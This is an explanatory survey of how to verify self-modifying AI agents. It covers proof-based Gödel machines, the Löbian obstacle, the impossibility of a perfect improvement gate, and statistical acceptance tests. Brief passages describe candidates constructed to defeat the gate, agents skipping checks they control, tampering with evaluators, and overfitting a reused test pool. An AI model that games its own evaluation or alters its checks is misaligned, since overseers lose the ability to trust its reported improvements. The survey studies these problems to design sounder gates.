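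Each technique has a prior probability P, which is higher for shorter techniques, and the searcher gives each one running time in proportion to P. If some technique would find a proof in f steps, the whole search needs at most a constant multiple of f/P steps. The search time therefore grows no faster than f as the problems get harder, and Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in this sense. But for a technique of 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, 1/P is 10²⁰. The search might take longer than the age of the universe to find a proof that this technique could find in one second.

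Before the machine switches to a new program, it must prove a target theorem:

u(state at t₁ with switch = 1, Env) > u(state at t₁ with switch = 0, Env)

The left side is the expected utility of handing control to the new program at time t₁, which is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. The right side is the expected utility of leaving the current program in place. Since the current program keeps searching, the right side includes the value of any better program it might find later. Once the machine has the proof, it switches to the new program, which may overwrite anything in the old one, including the proof searcher.

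Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal because the machine has compared it with waiting for any alternative the search might produce. Unlike a greedy gate, the target theorem takes into account better later versions that could be lost by switching.

Under Schmidhuber's theorem, a change is "globally optimal" only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial proof searcher, and the theorem does not establish how good the machine will become. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not contradict each other, but consistent axioms can still be false. If one of them stated that every customer includes an order number, the machine could correctly prove that it should delete the code for finding missing order numbers. The machine also judges a change by its current utility function, even if the change would replace that function. *Self-Modification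 of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concluded that self-modification is harmless only if the agent evaluates the future with its current utility function and anticipates the consequences of changing itself.

The machine must ignore any improvement that it cannot prove, and in some environments no target theorem has a proof. Schmidhuber gives modest examples of easy proofs. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, the machine may be able to show that the time saved is worth the time spent on the rewrite, without calculating either utility exactly. He also describes a relaxed version that adopts a change when it can prove that the change will not make things worse.

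Nobody has a comparable proof for a change whose benefit depends on how a language model responds to a new prompt. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which Schmidhuber co-authored, therefore relies on test scores. Other designs replace the proof with a statistical limit on the risk of accepting a change that is not an improvement.

### Why an agent cannot certify a successor like itself

A self-modifying agent's later actions depend on proofs it has not yet found. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the resulting difficulty in a 2013 draft, *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle*. A design "tiles" if an agent of that design would approve a successor of the same design.

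In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) work through the difficulty with a simple agent. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A component that the designers do not fully trust can suggest another action, but it must supply a proof, in some formal theory T, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the fallback if it is not. The designers can easily justify this arrangement because every action is either the fallback or one that T proves to be at least as good. The agent therefore never does worse than the fallback in expectation, provided that whatever T proves is true.

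Now suppose the suggested action is to install a successor of the same design with a better suggestion component. The agent has to prove in T that the successor will do at least as well as the fallback. It would naturally try to repeat the designers' argument:

1. By reading the successor's code, the agent proves that the successor will take only its fallback action or an action that comes with a valid proof in the successor's theory, T′.
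2. Let φ be the statement that a particular action is at least as good as the fallback, and let □φ be the statement that T′ proves φ. To conclude that the successor's action really is at least as good, the agent needs T to prove □φ → φ, which means "if T′ proves φ, then φ is true".
3. The agent needs this for every action that the successor might take after every observation it might make.

If T′ is the same theory as T, the second step fails because of Löb's theorem. For any consistent theory T that includes basic arithmetic, the theorem says:

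If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T can therefore prove that its own proofs of φ are reliable only when it already proves φ.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. This is equivalent to proving that adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

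If T proved □φ → φ for every action, it would also prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, this would make the fallback the worst of all possible policies. The proof requirement would then no longer exclude any action, so it would allow the customer-service agent to refund every customer ten times over.

The agent can still use any proof it has in hand, because a proof of φ in T is itself a reason to accept φ. But it cannot endorse in advance all the proofs that a successor might find. It needs to do so because it cannot foresee each of the successor's decisions, especially if the successor is more capable. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, treat this as a general problem of reasoning reliably about future versions that may be far more intelligent than the current agent.

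The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine cannot show that a successor with the same axioms will rely only on true theorems. It also cannot show this about its own future self, which matters because the target theorem compares switching now with continuing to search. If the machine's axioms were inconsistent, further search could find a "proof" for any program, and the machine might by chance adopt an excellent one. It cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that switching now is strictly better.

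This does not contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which shows that a switch with a proof is optimal but does not guarantee that such a proof exists. Some rewrites seem to avoid the difficulty. If the machine can prove that a new program will make the same decisions at the same times while using less electricity, the new program is better whether or not those decisions rest on true theorems. The difficulty matters when the new program would make different decisions, which is usually the reason for building one.

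### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Start with T₀ = ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and build a ladder in which each theory adds the assumption that the one below it proves only truths:

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + (if Tₙ proves φ, then φ), for every statement φ

An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆, which can approve one that reasons in T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches T₀ and cannot use this argument again, so if the customer-service agent rewrote itself every night, it would have to stop after a week. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand rewrites, but the designers would still have to set the limit in advance, and each successor would reason in a weaker theory than the version that approved it. Fallenstein and Soares, who take this remedy from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, do not consider it satisfactory.

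Designers could instead give the agent an axiom stating that its successor's proofs are reliable, even though the successor uses the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares show how this can fail, using an agent whose only goal is to press a button at some point. At each step, the agent can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later still. Given the axiom, the goal is met in both cases, so waiting is acceptable. The same argument applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

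This is called the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button because it cannot prove that its later self's proofs are reliable, and so cannot complete the argument for waiting. The Löbian obstacle therefore blocks some bad decisions as well as good ones, and a remedy has to remove the obstacle without bringing the paradox back.

Fallenstein constructed a more promising remedy, an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory can prove that the next one's theorems are true, as long as they belong to the class of statements that a finite computation can refute if they are false. "The agent never deletes the customer database" belongs to this class if a computer can simulate the environment. "The agent will press the button at some point" does not, because no finite period of waiting proves it false. Each theory also proves that the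 next is consistent, so the successors still become weaker in that sense, but the sequence never runs out and the agent can approve rewrites indefinitely.

The drawback is that the agent must express its goals in this restricted form. Fallenstein and Soares show that it can do so for expected utility if rewards lie between 0 and 1, later rewards get smaller weights, and the weights have a finite sum. The rewards after a distant enough step can then change the total by at most a small, known amount, so the agent can express the comparison between two actions as a series of comparisons over finite periods. The expected rewards, the weights and their sum must also be rational numbers that a program can compute.

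Other results depend on what the agent can prove about its environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors in environments described by causal graphs with a specific structure. Even then, a desirable property rarely carries over to successors by itself. Demski points out in *Understanding Trust* that the argument for one property usually relies on other features of the agent, which must carry over too.

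Löb's theorem does not directly affect a gate that relies on tests. A company that adopts the 64-task version because of its score is not claiming to have proved that the version's future reasoning is correct. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the rules for keeping versions also stay fixed outside the agent, so no version has to verify the next one's decisions about what to keep.

Fallenstein and Soares expect similar problems even in systems without formal proofs. They cite a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs to try to avoid the obstacle, but runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The paradox can arise whenever an agent trusts its successor enough to leave a task to it. An agent with authority over its own testing could skip a resource-intensive check because it expects the next version to run it, and the next version could do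 the same. The obstacle itself would return if an agent looked for a proof to gain very high confidence in its successor's code.

### A candidate that is good only if the gate rejects it

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic gate could accept every improvement and nothing else. They model the incumbent and the candidate as programs p and q. The true score J depends only on what a program does. In the simplest version, J(p) = 1 if p stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and J(p) = 0 otherwise. The gate V takes both programs as input and must always reach a decision. It is sound if it accepts only candidates with J(q) > J(p), and complete if it accepts all such candidates.

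Suppose a gate is both sound and complete, and let the incumbent be a program that always outputs 0. Moser and colleagues construct a candidate that runs the gate on itself and then makes the verdict wrong:

| Gate's verdict on the candidate | Candidate's output | True score of incumbent and candidate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 and 0 | False acceptance |
| Reject | 1 | 0 and 1 | Missed improvement |

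The candidate needs its own code to run the gate on itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists, for much the same reason that a program can print its own text. Since the gate always stops, so does the candidate. The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects the candidate, so no gate can be both sound and complete.

The same construction works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, such as expected reward or success rate on a benchmark, as long as not all behaviours get the same score. Moser and colleagues have also written their main theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, so the more important question is what the theorems imply for real gates.

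The result for a single gate is close to Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice showed that if some programs have a given behavioural property and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. Scoring higher than the incumbent is such a property. The new construction also gives a specific candidate on which a given gate fails, and it extends to a search problem that Rice's theorem does not cover.

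In the search problem, the gate receives the code of a proposer, a program that lists candidates, and must return one improvement if the list contains any, instead of judging every candidate. Moser and colleagues build a proposer whose first candidate is a program q and whose other candidates are all copies of the incumbent. The program q runs the search. If the search returns q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement. Otherwise, q outputs 1 and is the only improvement on the list, but the search has missed it by returning either a copy of the incumbent or nothing.

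Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always stops, and gives the wrong verdict with probability at most 1/3. Because it always stops, it can follow only finitely many sequences of coin flips on a given pair of programs. A deterministic program could simulate them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate if that probability is at least one half. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which is impossible.

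Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to construct a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. For each state that a gate with memory can reach, some candidate defeats it. Moser and colleagues do not model a human as a program, so the theorems do not cover a gate that consults a human and leave open whether the human would decide correctly.

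The theorem rules out a gate that is both sound and complete for all possible programs. Soundness alone is easy, since a gate that rejects everything never wrongly accepts a candidate. A more useful gate, like the Gödel machine's, accepts a candidate only with a valid proof that it is an improvement. Such a gate is sound as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

Moser and colleagues show that a proof-based gate must miss infinitely many improvements. A program could list every provable improvement by trying all possible proofs in turn. But no program can list every true improvement under the simple score they use, because it would have to identify every incumbent that runs forever without an answer. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of provable ones would produce that complete list, which is impossible. The company might accept this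 limitation, because a missed improvement leaves the incumbent in service, while a false acceptance may replace it with a worse version.

The construction also needs a candidate that can compute the gate's decision about itself. A new line in the customer-service agent's prompt cannot do this, because it cannot run the company's test suite. A candidate that only predicts the decision will sometimes be wrong. If it predicts rejection, behaves well and is accepted, the gate's decision was correct. Moser and colleagues note that the construction fails if the proposer generates candidates without feedback from the gate or any way to model it, although they regard this as a strong restriction. The result for all programs still holds, but it does not rule out a sound and complete gate for a limited class of changes.

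### Exact decisions within fixed limits

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting the evaluation. They replace J with a bounded score J_T, which is 1 if the program outputs 1 within T steps and 0 otherwise. The proposer submits at most B candidates and has a fixed number of steps to produce each one. The gate runs the incumbent for up to T steps, does the same with each candidate that arrives in time, and returns the first that scores higher than the incumbent. This procedure always stops. Any candidate it returns is better on the bounded score, and it finds a better one if any arrived in time.

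The self-referential candidate can no longer contradict the gate's verdict, because it would have to run the gate first. The gate runs each program for up to T steps, so running it takes more than T steps in total. The candidate therefore produces no answer within its T steps and scores 0. The limits can vary with the incumbent and the proposer, as long as the gate can calculate them before it begins.

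An exact bounded score for an agent that talks to customers requires further assumptions. Moser and colleagues assume a fixed number of turns, finitely many possible actions and replies, a time limit on each action, and rewards and probabilities that a program can calculate as exact fractions. The gate can then add up the rewards from every possible conversation, each weighted by its probability. But ten possible replies at each of 20 turns could produce 10²⁰ conversations. Real customers also write free text, and the company does not know the probability of each reply. In practice, the gate has to use a sample of conversations, so luck can again affect its decisions.

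### Accepted updates that lower the true score

Even an acceptance test that measures the bounded score perfectly can accept a series of harmful changes. Moser and colleagues construct a series in which each update raises the bounded score and lowers the true score. Suppose the customer-service agent has 100 tasks and the test stops each attempt after a minute. The first version solves every task but always takes slightly longer than a minute, so its bounded score is 0. In each round, the new version solves one of the slow tasks within the time limit but can no longer solve another at all.

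| Accepted updates | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved late | Not solved | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 98 | 1 | 99 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

After i updates on n tasks, the measured score is i and the true score is n − i. The true score therefore falls as the measured score rises, even though the measurements contain no errors and no candidate refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. The guarantee for each decision applies to the bounded score, and repeating the decision does not extend it to the true score.

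Whether the agent has become worse depends on what the company wants. If customers leave after a minute, a late answer is worthless and the measured score is the right one. If they are willing to wait, the company has lost half of its successful answers. A task solved within the time limit counts towards both the measured score and the true score, so a version that measures 50 solves at least 50 of the tasks. If a judge passes failed answers, the true score can be lower than the measured one.

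A test with a longer time limit reveals the damage, since the first version would score 100 and the last 50. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a short limit in every round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests. They constructed this chain by hand, so it shows that such a decline is possible but not how often it happens in practice.

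### Narrower claims that can be proved

Stronger guarantees may be possible when an agent can make only certain kinds of changes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) examines an agent that repairs small programs with true-or-false inputs. In the four-input version, one operator combines the first two inputs, another combines the last two, and a third combines the results. Each operator is AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one input is true), and all three start as AND. Under the original permissions, the agent can change the first two operators but not the third.

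The target program is (v₁ AND v₂) OR (v₃ AND v₄), which outputs true when v₁ and v₂ are true and v₃ and v₄ are false. But all three operators give false when both of their inputs are false, so the lower operator for v₃ and v₄ must output false in this case. The top operator is still AND, so the repaired program outputs false. No repair within the original permissions can therefore be correct, however good the agent's search becomes. If the company lets the agent change the top operator to OR, the agent can reach the target.

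A better search can improve results without making any new target reachable. In Lu's experiment with eight inputs and full permissions, the agent could reach 2,187 targets. When it tried candidates blindly, it needed an average of 1,094 calls to the checker to find the right program. When it skipped candidates that earlier counterexamples had ruled out, the average fell to 10.42. The second method would score far higher on a benchmark that allowed only 20 calls, although both methods can eventually reach the same targets. The experiment used explicit search procedures instead of a language model, so it does not show how much feedback would help a real coding agent.

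Lu proves a general version of this distinction. Suppose an update does not make the checker accept tasks on evidence it would previously have rejected, and the new version's default permissions are among those the old version could have received. Then every task the new version can solve by default already had an acceptable solution within the old version's permitted options. If the 64-task customer-service agent differs from the incumbent only in its prompt, its real gains come from using the actions already available better. A new refund tool could make some requests solvable for the first time.

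Proofs about permissions can also show that the harm from a change is limited. Suppose the code that issues refunds rejects any single refund above $500, and the agent can edit its prompt but not that code. Then no prompt change can produce a larger single refund, and by induction no series of prompt changes can. The proof uses only the refund code and the edit permissions, with no assumptions about the language model, but it does not show that refunds within the limit go to the right customers.

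## Statistical tests for a sequence of changes

A company that cannot prove a change is an improvement can still limit how often it adopts a bad one. For a single decision, it can use a standard statistical test, such as one that a rewrite no better than the current version would pass only 5% of the time. But the risk of a false acceptance accumulates as the agent keeps proposing rewrites. If it proposes one every night, none of them helps and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false acceptance after n nights is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That probability exceeds one half after 14 nights, and over a year the company should expect about 18 false acceptances. Each accepted rewrite also becomes the current version, so after a harmful one is accepted, the next rewrite has a weaker version to beat.

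The company therefore needs a limit for the whole run, either on the probability of ever adopting a change that is no better or on the share of adopted changes that do serious harm. The choice greatly affects how many good changes the company adopts.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

Recent gates compare the candidate and the incumbent on the same tasks. For each task, let X be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's. If each task is scored only as solved or unsolved, X is 1 when only the candidate solves it, −1 when only the incumbent does, and 0 when they have the same result. In the comparison where the candidate solved 64 tasks and the incumbent solved 60, X was 1 on 12 tasks, −1 on 8 and 0 on 80.

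The gate then bets on the candidate. It starts with evidence of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of its current evidence on each task:

Eₙ = (1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂) … (1 + λXₙ)

With λ = 0.2, a win multiplies the evidence by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected evidence never rises above 1. The probability that the evidence still reaches 20 by luck is at most 1/20. If it were higher, a gambler who started with 1 and stopped at 20 would make a profit on average, which is impossible when no bet is favourable. In general, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α, which is known as Ville's inequality.

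The word "ever" means that the betting test is anytime-valid, so the company can check the results after every task and stop whenever it likes without raising the error rate above α. An ordinary test is valid only for a number of tasks fixed in advance. If the company checked an ordinary test after every ten tasks and stopped at the first good result, it would accept too many useless changes.

After 12 wins and 8 losses, a stake of 0.2 leaves evidence of 1.2¹² × 0.8⁸ ≈ 1.5, short of the 20 needed for a 5% error rate. With ten times as many tasks in the same proportions, the evidence would end at about 56, and the gate would accept the candidate. With a stake of 0.5, the evidence would end at about 0.5 on the smaller test and 0.001 on the larger one, because it then tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the versions differ. Large stakes confirm big improvements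 quickly but usually miss small ones. A gate can also run several stakes in parallel and average their evidence, since an average of fair games is fair.

### An error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. Their design first appeared in October 2025, and a later revision sets out its conditions in more detail. The company chooses δ, the probability of ever making a false acceptance that it is willing to tolerate. The k-th candidate to reach the test gets the error rate

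αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

and the gate accepts it only if the evidence reaches 1/αₖ. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first K error rates add up to δ[1 − 1/(K + 1)], which stays below δ however long the run lasts. With δ = 0.05, the first candidate needs evidence of 40, the second needs 120 and the tenth needs 2,200.

The main theorem follows because the probability of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the probabilities of the separate errors. The probability of ever accepting a candidate that is no better is therefore at most δ. The errors do not have to be independent, and the agent can use everything it learned from earlier tests to write the next candidate.

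The theorem requires valid evidence within each test. The company must freeze the candidate, the incumbent and the scoring rule before it draws the test tasks. It must reserve αₖ before it sees any results and count failed and interrupted tests, because restarting the count would use the same budget twice. The agent must have no way to alter the evaluator, the test data or the budget records. A certificate covers only the evaluator that the company used to issue it.

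If the true score keeps the same definition throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted change raises it. The theorem does not guarantee that the gate will accept any change. The test also makes a weaker comparison than the Gödel machine does, because it compares the candidate only with the incumbent on one score, and not with the better versions that further search might have found.

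The company also has to test what it will adopt. If an agent retrains its model at a lower learning rate and the new model passes, the test supports adopting that model, but it doesn't show that the lower rate will work next time. To adopt the lower rate as a rule, the company would have to compare repeated training runs.

Fresh tasks are expensive, but Wu and colleagues show that a company can reuse a fixed pool of tasks if it draws a new random sample, with replacement, for each frozen candidate. The guarantee then covers only performance on the pool, so an agent that gradually learns the pool can keep passing without getting better at anything else.

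All of the statistics come from earlier work. Wu and colleagues cite high-confidence policy improvement (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) as an earlier method with probabilistic guarantees for repeated updates. It uses data from earlier policies (rules for choosing actions) to estimate how much reward a new policy would earn, and tests whether that reward exceeds a threshold the user sets.

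### What the budget achieved in trials

Wu and colleagues first tested the budgeted gate on a program that estimates integrals, where each change altered how finely the program divides an interval. The true score was the share of 36 functions that the program integrated to within a set error, so they knew which changes helped. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A gate that adopted any change that looked better on eight sampled tasks made at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. The budgeted gate made none, and its final score averaged 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the other gate, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons.

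But a gate that tested each candidate at 5%, with no error budget for the whole run, also made no false acceptances and reached the same final score with slightly fewer comparisons. When the integrals had to be computed more accurately, even the eight-task check made no errors, and the budgeted gate only added computation.

A second simulation mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes. The budgeted gate made a false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the gate that tested each candidate at the 5% level. The second gate's rate was low for 40 rounds because there were few opportunities for error. Only about 12 of the 40 proposals in a typical run had no effect, and a quick check on four observations removed more than two-thirds of those before the main test.

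The budget lowered the error rate but did not lead to better agents. Almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and the gate without a budget accepted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000 in each setting. The budgeted gate also rejected more good changes. When the largest available gain was 0.25, it accepted 5.0 helpful changes per run instead of 5.4. When the largest gain was 0.10, it accepted 0.3 instead of 1.3, and the average final score was about a quarter as high. A budget is more useful when false acceptances are likely to be harmful, as they were in the integration experiment with the eight-task check.

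Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on a real learning system, an image classifier trained on the 100 categories of photographs in ImageNet-100. In each of two rounds, they trained copies of the current model further at three learning rates. They submitted the best copy for testing if it beat both the current model and a copy trained at the unchanged rate. The test used 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 images.

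In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954, a gain of 11.9 points, so the gate accepted the candidate. The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development, but it had 401 wins and 405 losses in the test, so the gate rejected it. On a separate set of 12,804 images, the accepted change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected candidate's accuracy differed from its parent's by only 0.04 points.

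The run shows that the procedure can accept one change, train new candidates from the result and reject the next. Two decisions are too few to show how often the gate would err over hundreds of decisions, and a plain 5% test would have led to the same ones. The researchers chose this setup after an earlier one produced no candidate worth testing. In the revision, they do not count some gains from older experiments as certified, because the plotted bounds do not support acceptance.

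### How many tasks a test needs

Wu and colleagues give a formula for the cost of a simpler test, which uses a fixed number of tasks and a bound by Hoeffding on the average of random quantities within a known range. If the true gain is μ, the test accepts with probability at least 1 − β when the number of paired tasks satisfies

n > (2/μ²) [√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β)]²

Suppose the true gain is 2 points (μ = 0.02), the budget is δ = 0.05, and the company wants an 80% chance of accepting the change (β = 0.2). At the first test, ln(1/αₖ) = ln 40 ≈ 3.69 and ln(1/β) = ln 5 ≈ 1.61, so

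n > 5,000 × (1.92 + 1.27)² ≈ 51,000

At the tenth test, ln 2,200 ≈ 7.70, and the number rises to about 82,000.

These numbers of tasks are sufficient, but a good test can need far fewer. Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case, in which the candidate and the incumbent differ on every task. In the customer-service example they differ on only 20% of tasks, so the average difference varies much less. The last column below uses a standard approximation for a paired test that takes this into account.

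| Test number | Error rate αₖ | Sufficient pairs by Hoeffding's bound | Approximate pairs if versions differ on 20% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 51,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 60,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 82,000 | 9,000 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 113,000 | 14,000 |

The number of pairs required depends more on the size of the gain than on the test's position in the run. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number, while going from the first test to the hundredth only doubles or triples it. Even the smallest number in the table is far more than a company with 100 test tasks can supply.

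If the company cannot enlarge its test sets during the run, the gate becomes less and less likely to accept changes. In the second simulation, with at most 512 observations per test, the gate had a 24% chance of confirming a gain of 0.10 at the first test and a 5% chance at the tenth. A better test would help, but no test with the same error rate and data could have had more than a 15% chance at the tenth. Wu and colleagues also prove that, with such a cap on win-or-loss observations, the budgeted gate will accept only finitely many changes, however long it runs. Their bound on that number is too large to be useful for predicting when a real system would stop improving.

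### Testing each change separately

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies a betting test to each candidate separately, with α = 0.05 and a stake of 0.5. Ties have no effect, and the test accepts a candidate once the evidence reaches 20. At these settings, even a candidate with no losses needs eight wins. As the paper states, the guarantee covers a single decision between one candidate and one incumbent, not the whole run, so the expected number of false acceptances can still grow with every useless candidate tested.

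In the experiments, small Qwen2.5 models solved school mathematics problems, and another language model suggested one change to their prompt in each round. The gate used the same 40 problems every round, and a separate set of 120 measured the true effect of each accepted change. ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so removing it would be one large and known improvement. Across five runs for each of two models, a greedy gate accepted an average of three or more changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no improvement on the separate problems. PACE accepted the real improvement in every run and nothing else. With the larger model, accuracy rose by 0.74 under PACE and 0.54 under the greedy gate, but the greedy results varied too much for five runs to establish this difference.

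PACE also stopped tests early and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the greedy gate. But when the planted improvement was smaller, about 0.18, PACE gained 0.14 on average, while the greedy gate gained the full 0.18, although 17% of the changes it accepted were harmful. In another experiment, where the models' answers varied from run to run and no large improvement was available, the greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 useless or harmful changes per run, while PACE accepted almost none.

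ZayxShawn argues that a correction across rounds is unnecessary in practice, because one such correction was so cautious that it sometimes missed the planted improvement. Omitting the correction is reasonable for a short run in which an occasional useless change does little damage, but less so for an agent that proposes changes every night. Reusing the same 40 problems also weakens the guarantee, even for single decisions, because an agent that tailors its next prompt to those problems may win on them without improving in general. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of this reuse to experiment.

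*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) addresses the problem that an agent's changes alter the data on which the company later judges it. If the customer-service agent starts to grant refunds quickly, more customers may ask for them, and last month's requests will no longer represent next month's. Sengupta's system, SEA, keeps the language model fixed and tests changes to the harness with a gate based on the Statistical Gödel Machine. The gate has a fixed error budget and uses a wider margin of error to allow for such shifts. Sengupta calls the claim that the guarantees hold in this setting an "open conjecture".

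In live trials on 52 software repair tasks, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in one run per model. Sengupta left the gate for harness changes out of these trials because it took too long, so the gains are evidence for other parts of the system, not for the gate.

### Limiting the share of harmful changes

Even if a test has a low false-positive rate per candidate, a large share of the changes it accepts can be false positives. Suppose 5 of 100 candidates are real improvements, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate detects 80% of them. It accepts 4 real improvements and about 5 of the other 95 candidates, so more than half of the accepted changes are not real improvements.

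Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit this share directly, but they count only serious losses. Their gate, TRUST, has a tolerance ε, which is 0.10 in the experiments. A change is unacceptable if it lowers the true score by ε or more. If R is the number of accepted changes and F the number of unacceptable ones among them, TRUST limits

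E[F / max(R, 1)] ≤ q

where q is 0.30 in the experiments. The candidate has to provide evidence that it loses less than 10 points, which is easier than showing that it gains.

TRUST also allocates its budget differently. With 30 rounds and q = 0.30, the default plan allocates 0.01 to each round and allows an error rate of 0.01 × (R + 1), where R is the number of changes accepted so far, up to a fixed maximum. The first candidate needs evidence of 100. After four acceptances the error rate is 0.05, so the next candidate needs only 20. The gate can accept weaker evidence at this point because one bad change among five would be only a fifth of the accepted changes. A language model reads the history and moves some of the budget towards promising candidates. If it chooses poorly, the gate may miss improvements, but the guarantee still holds because the model sets the error rate before the test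 starts.

The gate draws its tasks from a fixed pool and returns them after each round, so later candidates may score higher partly because of feedback on the same tasks. TRUST makes the test stricter when this is likely. It rescales score differences to a range of 0 to 1, where the threshold for an unacceptable loss is (1 − ε)/2 = 0.45. It then adds to this threshold β times the probability that the next task has been used before. If β = 0.01 and all remaining tasks have been used, the threshold rises to 0.46. On the original scale, the candidate must then show a loss of less than 8 points instead of 10.

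The guarantee assumes that reuse inflates scores by no more than this allowance. Gao and colleagues give no way to estimate the right β from data, so a company would have to guess how much its agent has learned from the test.

They compared TRUST with other gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, using two language models. Each of the six combinations of benchmark and model had five runs of 30 rounds, and the table averages the results over all six. The largest fall is the biggest drop from an earlier version to a later one within a run.

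| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that were no improvement | Improving candidates accepted | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 50.6% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14.3% | 0.05 |

The fall from 45.59% to 2.78% covers all accepted changes that failed to improve the score. The theorem limits only the share that lose 10 points or more, and only to 30%, so it does not guarantee the much better result seen in the experiment. It is also unclear how much that result depends on TRUST's particular rules, since PACE accepted an even smaller share of useless changes without any budget for the run.

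The greedy gate's final gain was only 1.2 points below TRUST's, even though nearly half of its accepted changes were useless or harmful. It accepted many more of the real improvements than TRUST did, which made up for most of the damage. But it also lost about 5 points at some point in a typical run, which matters if customers are using the agent at the time.

The Statistical Gödel Machine did poorly because its test pool held only 200 tasks. With 200 pairs and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding test accepts a change only if the measured gain is above 19 points at the first test and 28 points at the tenth. A variant with a different bound accepted no changes in any run.

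### Small permitted losses can add up

If a gate allows small losses, they can add up to a large decline. Suppose the company accepts any change that loses no more than 1 point against the current version. Ten accepted changes can lose 10 points in total, even though each one met the company's rule. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in 2021 for medical software that learns after approval, and called it bio-creep. According to Wu and colleagues, Feng's team also proposed comparing new versions with earlier approved ones and limiting the number of bad approvals.

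TRUST's main guarantee does not prevent bio-creep. If ten accepted changes each lose 9 points, none exceeds a tolerance of 10, so the share of unacceptable changes is zero. Gao and colleagues also give a lower bound on the final gain. It is nearly all the expected gain from the good candidates that the agent proposes, minus two kinds of loss. The first is the loss, up to the tolerance ε, from each accepted change that makes the agent worse. The second is any expected loss beyond ε, weighted by the test's error rate.

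This bound guarantees progress only if the gains from good proposals exceed the tolerated losses. With ε = 0.10 and ten harmful acceptances, it may subtract as much as 100 points. It also applies only when the test samples are large but still a small part of the pool, which is hard to arrange with 200 tasks. In the experiments, the largest average fall in any combination was 0.27 points, so bio-creep did not occur there, but the theory does not rule it out elsewhere. Setting ε to zero would remove the tolerated losses, but the proof that TRUST eventually accepts good candidates requires a positive tolerance.

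The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids bio-creep on the score it tests because it requires every change to strictly improve that score. Other abilities can still decline. If the customer-service agent gets better at refunds with every change, it can slowly get worse at complaints without lowering its overall score.

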